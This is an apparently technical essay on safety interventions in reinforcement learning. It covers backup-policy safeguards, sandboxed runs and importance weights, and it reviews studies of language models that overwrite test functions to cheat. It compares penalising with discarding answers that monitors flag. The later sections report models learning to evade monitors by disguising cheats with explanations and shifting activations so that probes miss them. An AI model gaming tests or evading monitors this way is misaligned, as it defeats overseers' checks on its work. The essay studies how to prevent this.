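A policy trained with a good backup can learn to rely on it, because the policy gets credit for the backup's rescues. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) removes that credit. In its method, SAILR, a backup policy takes over when a proposed action is more dangerous than the backup's own choice by more than a set margin. The training record ends there, with a reward of −1 for the blocked action. The backup still keeps the robot safe, but its rewards are not used to train the policy.

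In SAILR, an intervention ends the episode and gives the policy a penalty. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the policy also loses all its future reward. Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy never triggers an intervention, however small the penalty, provided every state has at least one allowed action.

Real training only comes close to the best policy. Let p be the size of the penalty, γ the discount factor and ε the trained policy's shortfall on the penalised task. Then, without the safeguard,

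$$
\text{lost return}\le\Big(p+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P+\varepsilon,\qquad \text{added risk}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{p}
$$

Here P is the discounted probability that the comparison policy would trigger an intervention, and the added risk is relative to the same policy with the safeguard on. With γ = 0.99, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 increases the factor multiplying P only from 101 to 110, but cuts the bound on added risk by 90%. A large penalty therefore seems preferable if training still reaches the same ε, though that may be harder because large penalties make returns noisier.

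Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with PPO on a simulated running robot, which had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A safeguard that looked one step ahead allowed no violations in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe after the safeguard was removed. Safeguards that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without them. The likely reason is that the one-step safeguard let the robot reach states where every action was blocked. No action there could avoid the penalty, so training would favor policies that collected reward on the way and took the penalty at the end.

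Training with either kind of penalty optimises the bare policy's return using an assumed value for blocked actions. This objective equals J_bare only if the assumed value is correct.

### Mixing in unguarded runs

A sandbox, an isolated environment where dangerous actions do no lasting harm, lets the developer observe those actions instead of guessing. Suppose the safeguard is off in 10% of runs, all in a sandbox, and on in the rest. The overall probability of sampling a trajectory τ is

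$$
p_{\text{mix}}(\tau)=0.9\,p_{\text{guarded}}(\tau)+0.1\,p_\pi(\tau)\ \ge\ 0.1\,p_\pi(\tau)
$$

The importance weight p_π/p_mix therefore never exceeds 10, even if the safeguard is a hard mask. If the unguarded share is α, the limit is 1/α. This limit applies to the weight of a whole trajectory, whatever its length, provided the safeguard stays on or off for the entire run. Switching the safeguard at random at every step would limit only each step's ratio to 10, and the product of 1,000 such ratios could be enormous.

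Since the weights average one, their second moment is also at most 10. In the worst case, 10,000 runs are therefore equivalent to about 1,000 unguarded ones, no more than the sandbox runs would provide alone. The guarded runs usually add information. With the mask on C, the mixture samples C 2% of the time, and each of those samples has a weight of exactly 10. The second moment is about 2.65, so 100 samples from the mixture are equivalent to about 38 unguarded ones.

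The weights are still needed with mixing. If C earns −5, the weighted update to its logit averages the correct −0.90, but the unweighted update averages −0.11. PPO's clip would discard a rewarded sample with a weight of 10, so the weight should go outside the clip, as in decoupled PPO. A truncation cap of 10 leaves every weight unchanged at first, but ratios can exceed 10 once the policy changes after sampling.

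With these weights, training optimises J_bare, provided the sandbox responds as the real environment would. The weights correct for differences in action probabilities, but not in how the environment responds. If a command to delete files does nothing in the sandbox and earns an ordinary reward, training will not discourage the policy from deleting files. If the developer instead plans to add a safeguard after training, switching it on in 10% of runs bounds the weights for J_guard in the same way.

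### Putting the safety signal in the reward

Some bad behaviour, such as cheating on a coding test, does little harm during training. In these cases, the developer can always sample from the bare policy and put the safety signal in the reward or the advantage. The sampling policy then matches the deployed policy, so the developer doesn't need to correct for a safeguard, and training optimises the bare policy's return under the modified reward.

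*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) compared this approach with activation steering on programming problems where the models could overwrite the function that tested their code. A program received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, even if the model had overwritten the test function.

To detect cheating, Wu and Tang took 60 pairs of sentences, where one sentence in each pair expressed taking a shortcut and the other did not, and averaged the difference in a model's activations across the pairs. Their method, Advantage Modification, scores each answer's activations along the resulting direction, then lowers the reward of answers that score above their group's average before GRPO computes advantages. The steering method leaves the reward unchanged and instead removes the component along this direction from the activations while the model writes its training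 answers.

Each cell gives the percentage of test problems on which the model cheated when it could, then the percentage it solved when it could not cheat.

| Training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 / 1.2 | 78.9 / 1.9 |
| Steering during generation | 72.3 / 6.1 | 53.4 / 3.0 |
| Penalty from an LLM judge | 31.6 / 8.1 | 23.6 / 4.3 |
| Advantage Modification, subtracting | 64.8 / 4.2 | 47.8 / 3.0 |
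| Advantage Modification, multiplying | 24.9 / 12.0 | 15.1 / 5.1 |

When Wu and Tang trained the models without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of problems and Llama solved 6.8%, so the best method recovered most of the lost ability. Steering did worse on both counts, probably because any cheating it failed to prevent still earned the full reward. Wu and Tang don't say whether steering stayed on during the final test. If it was off, removing it may have caused some of the remaining cheating.

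The gap between the two versions of Advantage Modification comes largely from penalty size. For example, a successful cheat earns 3.5, and its shortcut score might be one standard deviation above its group's average. At the strength Wu and Tang used, subtracting leaves a reward of 1.5, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, while multiplying leaves about −1.6. At half that strength, multiplying would leave about +0.9, and Phi-4-mini cheated on 84.0% of problems with that setting.

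The judge's penalty, which used no activations, also beat both steering and the subtracting version. The results therefore support changing the reward more strongly than they support using activations to decide which answers to penalise.

### Penalising flagged answers or discarding them

When a monitor flags an answer, the developer can penalise it or leave it out of the update. Leaving it out trains the model to maximise its average reward on answers that pass the monitor.

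Suppose A is a correct answer worth 1, B is a failure worth 0, and C is a cheat that a faulty test also scores as 1. The policy picks them with the usual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The monitor never flags A or B, and the baseline is the average reward of the answers used. The table shows the average update to C's logit.

| Share of cheats flagged | Discard flagged answers | Subtract 1 from their reward |
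|---|---|---|
| None | +0.060 | +0.060 |
| 50% | +0.037 | −0.020 |
| 90% | +0.009 | −0.084 |
| All | 0 | −0.100 |

Discarding flagged answers can at best stop training from reinforcing the cheat, because the discarded answers are the ones that would discourage it. Penalising flagged answers keeps them in the update, which here makes cheating less likely once the monitor flags more than 37.5% of cheats.

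*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports the most detailed comparison on a language model, with Qwen3-4B trained on three tasks using ten random seeds each. On the coding task, the model could again replace the test function. Without a monitor, the model ended up cheating in every run on the standard problems.

Simply penalising answers that a monitor flagged helped little. The model still cheated in most runs, whether the monitor was an LLM judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. With the judge, the trained model solved 12.7% of problems, slightly more than before training and far less than a model trained without the loophole. A stronger judge raised this to 19.4%, although all the judges had similar accuracy before training. Discarding answers flagged by the judge did no better than penalising them.

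The researchers then combined several changes on the other two tasks. They lowered the threshold for flagging an answer, included easier problems, and either used a stronger judge or, with probes, discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. On medical questions, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, cheating fell by about 23 percentage points with either monitor, to the level seen in training without the loophole. Performance dropped by 1.2 points with the probe and did not drop with the judge. In a biography task that rewarded invented details, cheating fell by 86.2 points with the improved judge but by only 9 with the improved probe.

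In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which used Qwen3-4B on similar coding and medical tasks, the best interventions also matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant rise in cheating.

### Do models learn to evade the monitor?

Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects encourages the model to stop cheating, but also to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Bowen Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that penalising signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning could hide those signs without stopping the cheating.

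The same problem occurred in the Qwen3-4B coding runs, where the monitors never saw any reasoning. Models trained against the judge learned to make their cheats look legitimate. They added explanations after the code in 29% of their cheats, compared with 5% without a monitor, and printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%, so a second judge might not catch what the first one misses.

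Models trained against a probe first learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed. Later, their activations shifted so that the probe gave the same text a lower score, even though training used only the penalty and never differentiated through the probe.

In the same study, evasion depended on the design. The researchers built artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors. These did as well as or better than real monitors of similar accuracy, because the model had no pattern to exploit. Discarding answers flagged by a probe caused no shift in activations, although in some runs the model still cheated in ways the probe missed. In the example above, an undetected cheat scores a full point more than a detected one under the penalty. If the developer instead discards 90% of cheats, an undetected cheat has an advantage of only about 0.37 and a detected one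 has no effect, so the incentive to evade is weaker.

The size of the penalty is hard to choose. In the study, with a penalty of 3 and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt earned about 1.25. If false alarms stay at 10%, the monitor has to catch about 75% of cheats for honest attempts to earn more. Doubling the penalty lowers that figure to about 43%. But stronger penalties also went with larger shifts in activations. At double weight, with a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers.

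Making honest work more rewarding avoids this trade-off. On easier problems, only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to cheat. Conversely, Wu and Tang found that cheating took over sooner when they limited how many correct answers counted in each update.

### Objectives that need no importance ratios

Other researchers have designed objectives for off-policy data from the start. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, introduced OAPL, which maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the sampling policy μ. The best policy for this objective is

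$$
\pi^*(y\mid x)=\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-V^*(x))/\beta},\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]
$$

OAPL estimates V* from a group of answers to the same prompt and trains the policy by least squares, minimising

$$
\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-V^*(x)\big)\Big)^2
$$

OAPL fits the logarithm of the ratio rather than weighting samples by it, so no sample gets a large weight. But OAPL does not quite maximise the deployed policy's return, because the KL term also keeps the policy close to the sampler.

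Under a hard mask, π* gives blocked actions zero probability. The data contain no samples of the blocked action C, but fitting the allowed actions A and B exactly makes their probabilities add up to one, which leaves no probability for C. OAPL can therefore train the bare policy to imitate the mask without any evidence about the blocked actions. This is useful if the mask blocks only harmful actions, but the policy will also learn to avoid any good actions the mask blocks.

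The result depends on which probability is logged as μ. If it is the bare policy's probability instead of the masked one, the exact fit makes the probabilities of A and B add up to the pass rate of 0.8, so C keeps its probability of 0.2 after training. Ritter and colleagues used different values of β in the two formulas, so both results would hold only approximately in their set-up.

A soft safeguard also suppresses good actions. If C earns +5 and β is 1, the best policy under the leaky filter picks C only 12.5% of the time, down from 20% at the start. Collecting new data with the filter on would lower C's probability again.

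Ritter and colleagues tested OAPL only on stale data. On three mathematics competitions, it outperformed GRPO with importance sampling, even though it refreshed the sampler only every 50 updates and GRPO's data were at most one update old. On programming problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with OAPL on data up to about 400 updates old matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained with a version of GRPO. The OAPL model used about 200,000 sampled answers, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. This is good evidence that training can do without importance ratios when the sampler is an old copy of the learner. Staying close to such a sampler does little harm, whereas staying close to a guarded one preserves the safeguard's effects on which behaviors are suppressed or encouraged.

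Yao and colleagues derive group-relative REINFORCE, the method underlying GRPO, from a similar objective whose KL term measures divergence from the current policy. At the optimum, r − τ log(π/π_current) is the same for every answer to a prompt, where r is the reward and τ sets the strength of the KL term. They penalise squared differences in this quantity between pairs of answers. One gradient step on that penalty gives the ordinary policy-gradient update with the group's average reward as its baseline, and the derivation makes no assumption about which policy sampled the answers.

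However, the solution is unique only if the samples cover the action space well enough. With C masked, the pairs determine how probable A should be relative to B but don't constrain C, and the first update leaves C's logit unchanged. OAPL avoids this problem because it fits each probability to an absolute level.

Yao and colleagues also use their derivation to justify reweighting the data. Giving high-reward answers more weight produced higher rewards than GRPO when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Dropping some of the failures also worked well in tests with a smaller model. But with a safeguard or monitor, the failures include the flagged answers, so dropping them would remove the examples the model learns from to avoid the behaviour.
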